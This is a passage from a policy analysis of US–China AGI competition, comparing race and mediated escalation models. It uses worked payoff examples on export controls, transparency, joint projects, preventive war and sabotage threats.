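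The promise does not have to be fully convincing, however, because rivals may also doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage. In the earlier inequality for preventive attack, with all three probabilities at one half, an attack is worthwhile if the risk of nuclear escalation is below 6.25 per cent. If reassurance leads the rival to put the chance that the United States would use its advantage at 20 per cent instead of 50, the threshold falls to 2.5 per cent.

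The models also disagree about openness:

| What openness reveals | Race model | Mediated escalation model |
|---|---|---|
| The rivals are close | They may cut safety to get ahead | Neither expects the other to dominate it soon |
| One is far ahead and its lead is growing | They compete less | The one behind has more to fear |

Openness can therefore correct a mistaken fear, as it did with the missile gap, and still intensify a race. Delaney thinks that more shared knowledge of AI capabilities would probably make war less likely, but admits that a government could be alarmed to learn how advanced its rival was. Information about precautions is safer to share, because it can build trust without revealing who is ahead. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought that incident reports and information sharing between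 competing developers could make races among companies less intense, but was less certain about races between countries.

Hidden progress affects a race at once, because a state that secretly pulls ahead can change its own pace, but it can raise a rival's perceived threat only once the rival suspects it. Secrecy may then turn many small shifts in power into one large shock. In the example based on Fearon's model, the declining state keeps the peace while its rival's chance of winning a war rises from 40 to 80 per cent in ten small steps. If the rise is instead secret, and the declining state discovers it at 60 per cent and expects it to reach 80 in the next period, fighting is worth 3 to that state and waiting at most 1.9, so it attacks. If it learns of the rise only after it is complete, fighting is worth 1, and the stronger state can offer it that much. A leak is therefore most dangerous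 while the rise is under way.

### Export controls, transparency and joint projects

The disagreements lead to different advice on policy:

| Policy | Race model | Mediated escalation model |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Useful if they widen a lead that the leader uses to be more careful | Dangerous if the rival expects to fall permanently behind |
| Transparency | Share safety methods, but be wary of revealing a close contest | Reveal capabilities that rivals overestimate, and accept limits on those that they rightly fear |
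| Joint projects | A shared prize makes haste less rewarding, but helping the follower can narrow the gap | A shared project reduces the feared shift in power, but gives a hostile partner more to attack with |

A government considering export controls should first ask what its companies will do with a longer lead. If they will not use it for safety, the controls make the rival more fearful without making the technology safer. The case for controls is stronger if the government can commit its developers to extra testing and tell the rival what would end the controls.

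CNAS recommends keeping American technology out of China's AI development while opening diplomatic channels on AGI. It also proposes a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might act to prevent a Chinese AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented the report as a proposal for bombing, although an exercise is not a plan of attack. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* said the report's ideas could become official policy. Research on how to respond to a threat can therefore make a rival feel more threatened, which would make the diplomacy harder.

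The effect of a joint project depends largely on who takes part. Mueller suggests that even a multinational project that excluded China might reassure Beijing, if Beijing expected America's allies to restrain the project. In a race model, the same project could look worse to China because it would pool several competitors' resources.

Some policies work well in both kinds of model. Mueller says that many measures to make AI projects resilient pose little threat to other states, and that being able to trace covert attacks is clearly desirable. But resilience is not always stabilising. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became immune to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states that relied on threats to restrain each other would have only missiles left to threaten each other with.

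### Adding the cost of war to the race

An analyst can also combine the models by using one to supply a number for the other. In the RAND example, the reward for accelerating is 16 and the shared cost is 10, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a mediated escalation model shows that acceleration by either country raises the chance of war by 1 percentage point, and that a war would be a loss of 800 to each. The expected cost of war is then 8. The total shared cost becomes 18, which is more than 16, and the game becomes a coordination game:

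| Shared cost = 18 | Country 2 cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 cautious** | 60, 60 | 26, 58 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 58, 26 | 42, 42 |

Mutual caution is now an equilibrium, but a fragile one. A country does better by being cautious only if it is at least 89 per cent sure that its rival will be cautious too.

Both countries also have to accept the estimate. If country 2 puts the expected loss from war at 4, its total is only 14, so it accelerates and country 1 follows. Even if both accept 8, each has to know that the other does, or it will not be 89 per cent sure that the other will not accelerate. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation requires this common knowledge of the risks. Statements alone would not create it, because a government that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger of war.

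Adding a cost for war also risks counting war twice, because RAND's cost already includes instability between great powers. If 3 of the original 10 stood for war, the new total should be 7 + 8 = 15, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. But countries in RAND's model incur the cost only when AGI arrives, so a preventive war before then would be an additional cost.

A country's best reply to a racing rival doesn't change if the expected loss from war is 8 whether one country races or both do. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state preserves the peace by not striking first, so it is less willing to strike when war would be more destructive. In his AGI race, waiting does not reduce the danger. The effect of war on the game therefore depends on whether one country's restraint makes war less likely. If the expected loss from war were 8 with one country racing and more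 than 24 with both racing, caution would be the best reply even to a racing rival.

But the danger of war could also be greater when only one country races, because that country may pull far ahead. If the expected loss from war were 12 with one country racing and 4 with both, a country would gain 24 by joining the race instead of 16. A mediated escalation model can therefore strengthen the case for racing as well as weaken it.

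A threat of sabotage has a different effect, because sabotage would mainly harm the country that accelerates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this threat could lead countries to police their own AI development. In the RAND example, an expected loss of more than 16 from sabotage would make caution the best choice whatever the rival did. The threat would have to be credible, and carrying it out could start a war.

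With so many adjustable numbers, a combined model can fit almost any result. An analyst can explain a race by saying that both countries put the expected damage from war at 4, or explain restraint by saying that they put it at 8. Lowering the cautious country's chance of winning from 30 to 25 per cent raises the reward for accelerating to 20 and brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Even with every payoff fixed, a coordination game allows either mutual caution or mutual acceleration.

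The analyst should therefore record each number, its source and a prediction before the governments act. With a reward of 16, a shared cost of 18 and trust of 60 per cent on both sides, the model predicts that both countries will accelerate. If both slow down, the prediction was wrong, and the analyst should not raise the estimate of trust to 90 per cent afterwards to make the model fit. If experts put the expected cost of war between 2 and 14, the shared cost lies between 12 and 24, and the analyst cannot tell from the model which game the countries are playing.
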